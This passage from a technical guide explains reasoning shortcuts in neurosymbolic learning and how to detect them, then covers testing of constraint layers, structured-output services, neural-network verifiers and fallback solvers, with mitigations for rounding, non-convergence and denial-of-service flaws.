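Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting such shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the network's reading of it, and β the program that derives the label. The number of shortcuts is

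(number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The 1 stands for the correct reading. For exclusive-or, a network that reads both bits together can read 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, because both have the label 0. This gives four maps for that pair and, likewise, four for 01 and 10. Combining them gives 4 × 4 = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut is the inversion in the table.

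The number of shortcuts grows quickly when many combinations share a label. Each label shared by M combinations multiplies the number of maps that always give the right label by Mᴹ. Under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", three of the four combinations mean stop, so there are 3³ = 27 such maps, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

A misread Sudoku digit usually leads to a wrong grid, which can be detected by comparing it with the right answer. A shortcut can be far more widespread without being detectable this way. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained several systems to add two handwritten digits, using only some of the possible pairs. One of these systems, CCN+, always produces outputs that comply with the rules, but it identified only 3% of the digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

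### When someone reuses the concepts

Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops every time the rule requires it to.

Suppose someone installs the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that the vehicle may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. A pedestrian steps into the road, but the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian. The program correctly applies the rule to this output and allows the ambulance to go, which could be fatal.

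The shortcut also affects explanation and verification, which leave the car unchanged. If an engineer asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation will be a red light that isn't there. If a verifier proves that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" signal is on, this doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians, because the signal stays off when one appears.

### When the rules leave only one reading

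A designer can look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this search as a puzzle of assigning a concept to each group of images without breaking the rules. If the puzzle has only one solution, there are no shortcuts.

In one example, four groups of images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data specify only that the first and last digits add up to 3, and that the middle two do as well. Even if each digit must be used exactly once, the first group can be assigned any of the four digits, which determines the last, and the middle groups can then be assigned in two ways. Eight solutions therefore fit the data, and seven of them are wrong.

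The cause is symmetry, since swapping the middle two digits leaves their sum unchanged and the data can't determine which is which. Takemura and colleagues prove that when each concept is used exactly once, a unique solution requires that no swap of two concepts turns one solution into another. This condition is not sufficient. Suppose the second digit must be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which are rotations of one another. No swap turns one into another, so the condition holds even though there are three solutions.

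Even a rule without such symmetries can allow shortcuts. With yes-or-no concepts, the only way to relabel values is to swap yes and no for some of the concepts. The combinations that mean "stop" are pedestrian only, red light only, and both. No such flip maps this set to itself, yet the network can still confuse the three. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, proves that flips account for all the alternatives only when the valid combinations are the solutions of parity equations, which fix whether certain groups of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Exclusive-or is such a rule, but the "or" in the stop example is not.

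Xu also corrects the definition of symmetry that Takemura and colleagues use. Their definition applies the same relabelling to every concept, which makes no sense when some concepts are colours and others are sizes. One workaround is to pad all the lists of values to the same length. On CLE4EVR, a benchmark about the colour, shape, material and size of two objects, padding made 90.91% of pairs of solutions appear unrelated by any symmetry, compared with 0% when each concept had its own relabelling. The padded analysis also depended on the order in which a configuration file listed the attributes.

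A simpler test applies when the same network reads each item separately. Marconato and colleagues review a result that such a network can learn the right concepts if the rule gives a different label to each pair of identical concepts. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different, so a network that read every 4 as a 5 would label a pair of 4s as 10 instead of 8. Exclusive-or fails because two 0s and two 1s have the same label. For pairs, once the label error is small, the limit on the concept error is proportional to the square root of the label error, so making the label error 100 times smaller makes the limit 10 times smaller.

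The training data must include enough combinations for this to work. If they contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first new sum determines 5, which then determines 4 and 3, and 3 determines 2.

Marconato and colleagues also suggest training on the product as well as the sum. In the original two-pair example, the network could still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, since this gives the same sum and product, although they say that only the correct reading remains. A second task helps only if it rules out misreadings that the first one allows.

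### Where shortcuts appeared in trained networks

Training won't necessarily find a shortcut that exists. Xu trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits, ten times per task, and looked for cases in which wrong digits gave the right label. There were 94, and in all of them the correct answer was a product of 0. Zero times anything is zero, so if the network reads one zero correctly, misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all the cases involved 7 instead.

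None of the 94 cases occurred at the 48 answers where the theory had ruled out alternatives unrelated by symmetry. The theory also classed 12 other answers as ambiguous, but no cases occurred there, so a list of possible shortcuts can overstate the danger.

These cases are also milder than the inverted bits. Independent misreadings at each network's own error rate would have produced about 62 of them, and there were 94. Training therefore contributed something, but most of the 94 could have been ordinary misreadings that happened not to matter.

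### What checking costs

A single alternative solution proves that a shortcut exists and is quick to check, but proving that there is no shortcut can be much harder. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether the solution is unique is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder still, and finding the smallest set of extra concept labels that removes them is NP-hard.

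A search program finished in about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, though it stopped after finding 10,000 alternatives. The table shows how many shortcuts it found, first when several outputs could share a concept and then when each concept had to be used exactly once. The last column shows how many outputs a simple repair method had to assign to their correct concepts to remove all the shortcuts in the first count.

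| Benchmark | Network outputs | Shortcuts, sharing allowed | Shortcuts, each concept used once | Outputs fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or (MNIST-XOR) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of small digits (MNIST-Half) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Restricted digit sums (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Equations (MNIST-Math) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Object scenes (CLE4EVR) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
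| Shape patterns (Kandinsky) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

For the shape patterns and the first driving task, the repair had to fix every output, so the rules didn't help identify the concepts. These results somewhat overstate the problem, because the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples for each of the last four benchmarks, and a full training set would exclude more alternatives. The repair method also doesn't look for the smallest number of fixes. On the object scenes, choosing the outputs at random worked in 80% of runs, with about seven fixes.

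The second count is hard to interpret for driving because, as Xu points out, requiring each value to be used once has no natural meaning for about 20 detectors that output only yes or no.

### Labelling a few concepts

A few concept labels can resolve a lot of ambiguity. In the example with eight solutions, learning that the first digit is 0 leaves two solutions, and learning the second digit leaves one. Takemura and colleagues prove that with r concepts and k shortcuts, it takes at least log(k + 1) / log r labels, rounded up. Here that is log 8 / log 4 = 1.5, so at least two labels are needed. The worst case requires a label for every output on which the solutions disagree.

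This calculation assumes that the network treats all images of a digit alike. Real networks don't always do so, and a network may learn the labelled images by heart without changing how it reads the rest. Andolfi and Giunchiglia try to prevent this with prototypes. Their network turns each image into a vector z, and the vector of a labelled example serves as the prototype v for its concept. The probability of a concept depends on how close the image is to its prototype:

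p(concept c | image) = exp(−‖z − v_c‖²) / (sum of the same expression over all concepts)

How training on the rules moves an unlabelled image also depends on which labelled examples the image resembles. The researchers labelled one image per concept for the digit and shape tasks, and 126 images with all 21 concepts for the driving task.

The table shows F1 scores for the concepts. F1 is high only if the network finds most instances of a concept and raises few false alarms. The middle column gives scores for ordinary networks first trained on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies in the digit and shape tasks.

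| Task and system | No concept labels | Labels used for pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, DeepProbLog | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Digit sums, CCN+ | 1% | 22% | 95% |
| Shape patterns, DeepProbLog | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 8% | 5% | 16% |

On digit sums, the prototypes clearly made better use of the labels. On shape patterns, pretraining did almost as well, probably because red squares all look much alike. The driving result is poor. The score doubled, but it varied by about 15 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance. Prototypes work only if images of the same concept end up close together, which is much easier for a centred digit than for a pedestrian somewhere in a street scene. In driving, they did reduce the merging of different concepts into one, from 82% to 35% on the paper's measure.

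The method also needs a labelled example of nearly every concept. On shape patterns, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled image, and to 42% when two had none.

Labelling many images of a few concepts worked less reliably. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in the digit task, DeepProbLog scored 1%. Adding a term that encourages the network to use all the concepts raised its score to 96%, but the semantic loss scored only 31% with the same labels and term. With prototypes, the semantic loss scored 98%.

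### Changing the rules or the training

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tried to avoid shortcuts without concept labels. They represented the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for one specific statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", or its negation. The loss then directly penalizes the network outputs responsible for a broken rule.

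They tested this on the earlier task of learning the digit 6 from a rule about upside-down images. With the semantic loss, the network again satisfied the rule without recognising any sixes. It recognised 92.3% of them with the matrix method and 97.7% with DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars. When the missing digit was 9 instead, the network recognised 65.6% of nines with the matrix method and 96.2% with DeepStochLog.

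With the remedy by Li and colleagues, the network recognised 97.7% of sixes in their own experiment but none in this one. The two teams trained under different conditions, and the large difference suggests that avoiding this shortcut depends heavily on the details of training.

In a second experiment, the network learned the digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums determine 0 and 1 but allow three possible readings of the other digits. The matrix method and NeurASP both correctly identified 41.1% of the test digits, which is the share of 0s and 1s in the standard test images, so they had apparently learned those two digits and misread the rest.

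Takemura and Inoue then added more sums:

| Sums in training | Semantic loss | NeurASP | Matrix method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Also 0 + 2 | 19.1% | 97.4% | 68.3% |
| Also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 27.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to the training set leaves only one possible reading of the digits, because it fixes 2, and the original sums then fix 3 and 4. But the matrix method needed two more sums to get nearly every digit right, the semantic loss never came close, and DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. Once only one reading fits, a reasoning shortcut can't explain a score that low, because wrong digits would give wrong sums. Training must have failed in some other way. Learning concepts from labels alone therefore requires rules that determine them uniquely, but even with such rules, training may not find the concepts.

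### Finding a shortcut in a trained network

The most direct test is to label the concepts in a sample of images and compare the labels with the network's predictions. A few labels can be enough to expose a systematic error, and a single labelled image would be enough in the example with the inverted bits. Renaming the outputs fixes the problem if the network has only swapped the concepts' names, but it cannot separate two concepts that the network has merged.

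Without any concept labels, a developer can train several networks and compare the concepts they report. *bears*, a method from Marconato and colleagues, trains 5 to 10 networks and encourages them to find different solutions. In the driving example, one network might report pedestrians as red lights and another might report red lights as pedestrians, while both agree on green lights. The disagreement shows which concepts the labels and rules fail to determine, so the developer knows which ones to label first. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

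## How guarantees fail in use, and how to test them

The proofs behind constraint layers, masks and solvers assume that the tool was given the right rules, that its arithmetic is accurate enough and that a valid output exists. Any of these assumptions can fail in a deployed system, often without an error message. A tester should start with the rules because they are the easiest to check.

### Rules that the tool rejects, weakens or ignores

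Commercial services enforce JSON schemas by masking tokens, but each supports only part of the schema language. For example, a schema might limit generator A's output to between 0 and 60 MW. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*, the guide for Amazon Bedrock, both list numerical ranges as unsupported. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists them as supported on standard models but not on fine-tuned ones.

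| Service | Range on a number | Optional fields allowed | Response to an unsupported rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not supported | 24 | Error |
| AWS | Not supported | 12 | Error |
| OpenAI, standard models | Enforced | None | Error |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned models | Not supported | None | Error |

An error is the safest outcome because the developer notices it at once, but it can still be a surprise when a system moves to another provider. For example, a schema with 20 optional fields is within Anthropic's limit but over the limit on Bedrock, even though Bedrock also runs Claude models.

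It is worse when a tool weakens a rule silently. Most of Anthropic's software helpers avoid the error by moving the unsupported rule out of the schema and into the field's description. The model can then read the rule, but the mask doesn't enforce it. Some helpers check the response against the original schema afterwards. The TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas doesn't, so a record giving A 75 MW would pass. AWS accepts a default value for a field but treats it only as a hint. According to Databricks' *Structured outputs*, the company's service does not enforce length or size limits on objects and arrays.

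You can test a rule by sending a request that gives the model a reason to break it, such as a message reporting that A is running at 75 MW. If the record contains 75, nothing is enforcing the limit. If it contains 60 or less, the mask works, but the record is false. When a record reports a fact, it may be better to leave the range out of the mask and check the value afterwards, so somebody sees the abnormal reading.

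### Replies that don't match the schema

Replies can fail to match even a supported schema in some documented cases. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the reply may not match the schema, but it still has status code 200, which normally means success. OpenAI reports refusals in a separate field. All three services can return incomplete JSON when a reply reaches its token limit, and OpenAI's content filter can also cut a reply short. These replies carry a label or field that identifies the problem, which a program should check before reading the record.

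Some exceptions aren't flagged in the response. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3", and the response completes normally. A program that looks for an exact match would fail to recognise this permitted value, so it should ignore capitalisation.

OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fill the fields when the input is unrelated to the schema. The test set should therefore include a message that mentions neither generator, with an agreed reply, such as null in each field.

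The order of the fields can change too. Anthropic's service puts required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If the answer field is required and the reasoning field is optional, the model writes its answer before its reasoning. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. It recommends asking for a short explanation instead and leaving the reasoning to the model's thinking mode, where the mask doesn't apply.

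### Valid within a tolerance

With numerical layers, "valid" usually means valid to within a tolerance. In the October 2026 comparison by Aebersold and colleagues, an output typically counted as feasible if every violation was below 0.001 or 0.0001. Whether a violation that small is harmless depends on the units. For example, power engineers often express power as a fraction of a fixed base. If the base is 100 MW, a tolerance of 0.001 is 0.1 MW.

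A later program may not allow the same tolerance. If it accepts at most 60 MW, it will reject a schedule with 60.0004 MW. The designer can allow for this by setting the layer's limit at 59.999 MW, so an overshoot of 0.001 MW is still within the real limit. But this margin removes some valid schedules. At a demand of 120 MW, it removes the only one, (60, 60). It also doesn't help with equations, which leave no room for a margin.

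Rounding can also undo a repair. Projection turns the raw prediction (45, 60) into (42.5, 57.5). If the final record holds whole megawatts and the program rounds halves up, the user receives (43, 58), which totals 101 MW instead of 100. Rounding A and then computing B from the balance gives (43, 57), which is valid. To find errors like this, tests should check the record the user receives, after all rounding and unit conversion, as well as the layer's output.

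### Repair that does not converge

Some methods in the comparison failed by much more than a tolerance. One test had several nonlinear equations and only one valid output for each input. On that test, FSNet, which reduces violations by gradient descent, produced valid outputs 51% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across ten training runs. A single run could have given a much better or worse figure.

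DC3 has results for only two of the six synthetic tests. Aebersold and colleagues attribute its failures to the completion step, which breaks down on ill-conditioned problems, where a small change in the equations causes a large change in the solution. Damping each correction protects against this. When they removed the damping from their own method on one test, two of ten training runs gave worse answers.

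On the power-flow task with 576 constraints, ENFORCE and SnareNet didn't converge. FSNet gave no valid outputs, and its largest violations exceeded 10¹⁵, yet its average cost was only about 27% of that of the paper's own method. An unusually good objective value can therefore be a sign that outputs violate the constraints, since supplying electricity costs less if the schedule doesn't have to meet demand.

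Conventional solvers can fail too. IPOPT, a widely used solver for nonlinear constraints, didn't converge on the task of arranging buildings for wind comfort, so it couldn't have served as a fallback there.

The usual sign that a repair has not converged is that it reached its step limit. The test is to recalculate every violation after the last step and reject the output if any is too large. This works only if the program that calculates the violations is accurate. Aebersold and colleagues point out that if it is wrong, the final design satisfies the wrong constraints. When a neural network simulates the physics, as in the aircraft and wind tasks, testers should therefore check a sample of designs with a more accurate simulation.

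### When rounding breaks a proof

A verifier's proof may not hold for a deployed program that rounds or orders its sums differently. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. The sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

therefore gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. A verifier that used the first order could "prove" that a network's output never exceeds 0.5, while the deployed network used the second order and returned 1.

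A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The first addition then gives a range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. The final range, 0 to 2, contains both results, so the verifier can't certify that the output stays below 0.5.

Few verifiers work this way. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran five verifiers on nine small problems, with a limit of five minutes each. α,β-CROWN, which won the last two verification competitions, declared two unsafe networks safe on a CPU and one of them on a GPU. PyRAT made the same two mistakes on a GPU, where it can't control the rounding. On a CPU, where it can, it made no mistakes but finished only one problem. Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, rounds safely on both and finished two problems.

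The researchers had switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that α,β-CROWN normally runs first. With its competition settings, it had made no mistakes on the full set of 100 problems. The experiment shows that such errors happen in a leading tool but gives little evidence of how often.

A tester can search for counterexamples on the deployed program itself, with the same hardware and number format. It also helps to prove a slightly stricter property than needed, such as a limit of 59.9 MW instead of 60 MW, so that a small rounding error doesn't break the required limit.

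### Inputs with no valid output

At a demand of 130 MW, the two generators have no valid schedule, but a repair step may still return an invalid one. For example, a layer might alternate between enforcing the limits and enforcing the balance equation. Enforcing the limits gives (60, 60), which is 10 MW short. Enforcing the balance gives (65, 65), which puts each generator 5 MW over its limit. The layer switches between these two schedules until it runs out of steps, then returns the last one. A complete solver can prove that no valid schedule exists, but the surrounding program must still specify what to do next.

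For the generators, a sensible response is to supply 120 MW and raise an alarm about the missing 10 MW. Other systems have no simple default. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) argue that a fixed safe action can't work for a self-driving car, because the safest action depends on the speed of the car in front and the need to change lanes, among other things. The fallback then has to be a controller that takes the situation into account, and it needs as much testing as the main system.

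### Equations that are nearly the same

In some systems the network predicts the constraints and a solver at the end finds the answer. This creates another way to fail. Suppose that the network produces two equations:

a + b = 100, a + 1.001b = 100.04

The solution is (60, 40). If the network instead predicts 100.05 in the second equation, the solution is (50, 50), so an error of 0.01 moves 10 MW from one generator to the other. If the network also predicts 1 instead of 1.001, the equations have no solution. Many solvers then return NaN ("not a number"), the value for an undefined result.

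The *condition number* measures how close a set of equations is to this point. It is the ratio of the most to the least that the coefficient matrix can stretch a vector (its largest and smallest singular values). It is about 4,000 here and infinite for contradictory equations like these.

Wong and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows the network's weights can cause this failure deliberately. They attacked two artificial assignment tasks, a Sudoku variant in which the network reads the rules from a picture, and a speed planner that turns a photo of a traffic sign into constraints for a car. Their best method produced undefined outputs in 98% to 100% of attempts on every task, and for the speed planner they changed only the photo.

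As a defence, they added a layer that raises the smallest singular values until the condition number is below a chosen bound. With this layer, none of the attacks produced an undefined output at any of the four bounds tested. With a bound of 10, the share of correctly filled Sudoku cells also rose from 91% to 96%, though both figures varied widely between training runs.

However, the defence works by changing the equations, so an output can be defined but still invalid. For example, the equations a + b = 100 and a + b = 110 contradict each other. With a bound of 100, the altered equations have a solution, but it assigns about 303 MW to one generator and about −198 MW to the other. Wong and colleagues derive an estimate of the error that the change introduces, which a later program can use to accept or reject the answer. They also list bugs that made popular solvers return wrong answers or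 break their own constraints in unusual cases, which a check for NaN would miss too.

### Answers that come too late

A correct answer can still be useless if it takes too long. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys attacks meant to make a model slow or expensive to run rather than wrong, and notes that a car may not have time to act if it detects a pedestrian one second late.

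Systems that fall back on a solver are exposed to this even without an attacker. In the earlier example with a 10-second solver and a 1% failure rate, an answer takes 0.11 seconds on average. If someone sends only inputs on which the network fails, every answer takes about 10 seconds, roughly 90 times as long. A time limit protects the system from overload, but *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that the interrupted requests end in errors, so the system also needs a defined response for when the limit is reached.

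For language models, the delay can come from preparing the schema. AWS allows about 90 seconds for a new schema and advises customers to set their own time limit to at least 120 seconds. Anthropic stops preparing a schema after 180 seconds. Both keep the prepared schema for 24 hours, so a test that reuses one schema measures the delay only once, and testers should time the first request separately.

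A hostile schema can do more damage. Security advisories describe several flaws in XGrammar, the open-source masking tool. Recursive grammars could crash it (Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57809*), and its cache of prepared grammars could grow until it filled the machine's memory (OSV's *GHSA-389x-67px-mjg3*). In 2026, very deeply nested rules could still exhaust memory (Safety's *CVE-2026-25048*). An attacker must be able to submit a schema, so a service that accepts schemas from strangers should limit their size and nesting, and prepare them in a separate process that can crash without stopping everything else.

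### Checking the final output

A separate program that checks every final output against the original rules catches most of these failures, whatever their cause. It shouldn't reuse the schema, tolerances or unit conversions from the code that enforces them, or it will repeat any mistakes in them. Ideally, someone who didn't build the system would write the checker.

A checker can miss undefined values (NaN). In most programming languages, any "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false. If A must be at most 60, a checker that rejects outputs only when A > 60 is true will therefore accept NaN. Accepting outputs only when A <= 60 is true catches the error.

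Before release, the team should choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble and agree on the right response to each. For the two generators, the list might look like this:

| Input | What it tests | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of 0 MW | Lower limits | (0, 0) |
| Demand of 120 MW | A single valid schedule | (60, 60) |
| Demand of 120.0005 MW | The tolerance | Whatever the team has agreed |
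| Demand of 130 MW | No valid schedule | (60, 60) and an alarm |
| Missing demand | Faulty data | No new schedule, and an alarm |
| Raw prediction of (1,000,000, −1,000,000) at 100 MW | Convergence from far away | (60, 40) |

For the last test, the tester passes the prediction to the projection without running the network. The tester can therefore check the repair on predictions that the current network never makes but a later version might.

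### What 3,000 clean tests show

Stress inputs reveal weaknesses but not how often the system fails in ordinary use. For that, the tester needs a random sample of real inputs. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests, this falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

A tester who sees no violations in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. One violation raises that bound to about 0.16%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests with no violations. A service that answers a million requests a day could pass 3,000 tests and still produce up to about 1,000 violations a day.

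The tests must also be independent. If they consist of 100 slightly altered copies of each of 30 demand patterns, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10%. The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs an attacker chooses to cause failures, or a season with different demand.

Random tests also tend to miss rare situations. If one request in 10,000 has no valid output, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including at least one. The stress inputs have to cover these cases, but they don't count towards the 3,000, because the tester didn't draw them at random.

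### What to record, and when to test again

Once the system is in use, the operator should record the final violation rate, and also how far the repair moves each output, how many steps it takes, how often the system falls back on the solver and how long each answer takes. If the fallback rate in the earlier example rises from 1% to 10%, every output is still valid, but the average time per answer rises from 0.11 seconds to about 1 second. Such a rise often means that the inputs no longer resemble the training data.

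Every change to the model, the libraries or the hardware calls for new tests. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) describes an optimiser, added in XGrammar 0.1.23, that made the tool extremely slow on large grammars until version 0.1.24 fixed it. Tests of version 0.1.22 would not have revealed the problem. Changing the hardware or a numerical library can also alter the network's predictions. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes inputs for which the same network gives different predictions with different libraries, because the libraries perform the operations in a different order.

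After such a change, the count of clean random tests restarts at zero, since the old tests measured a different system. The provider of a hosted model may change the service without the customer installing anything, so those tests should also run on a fixed schedule.
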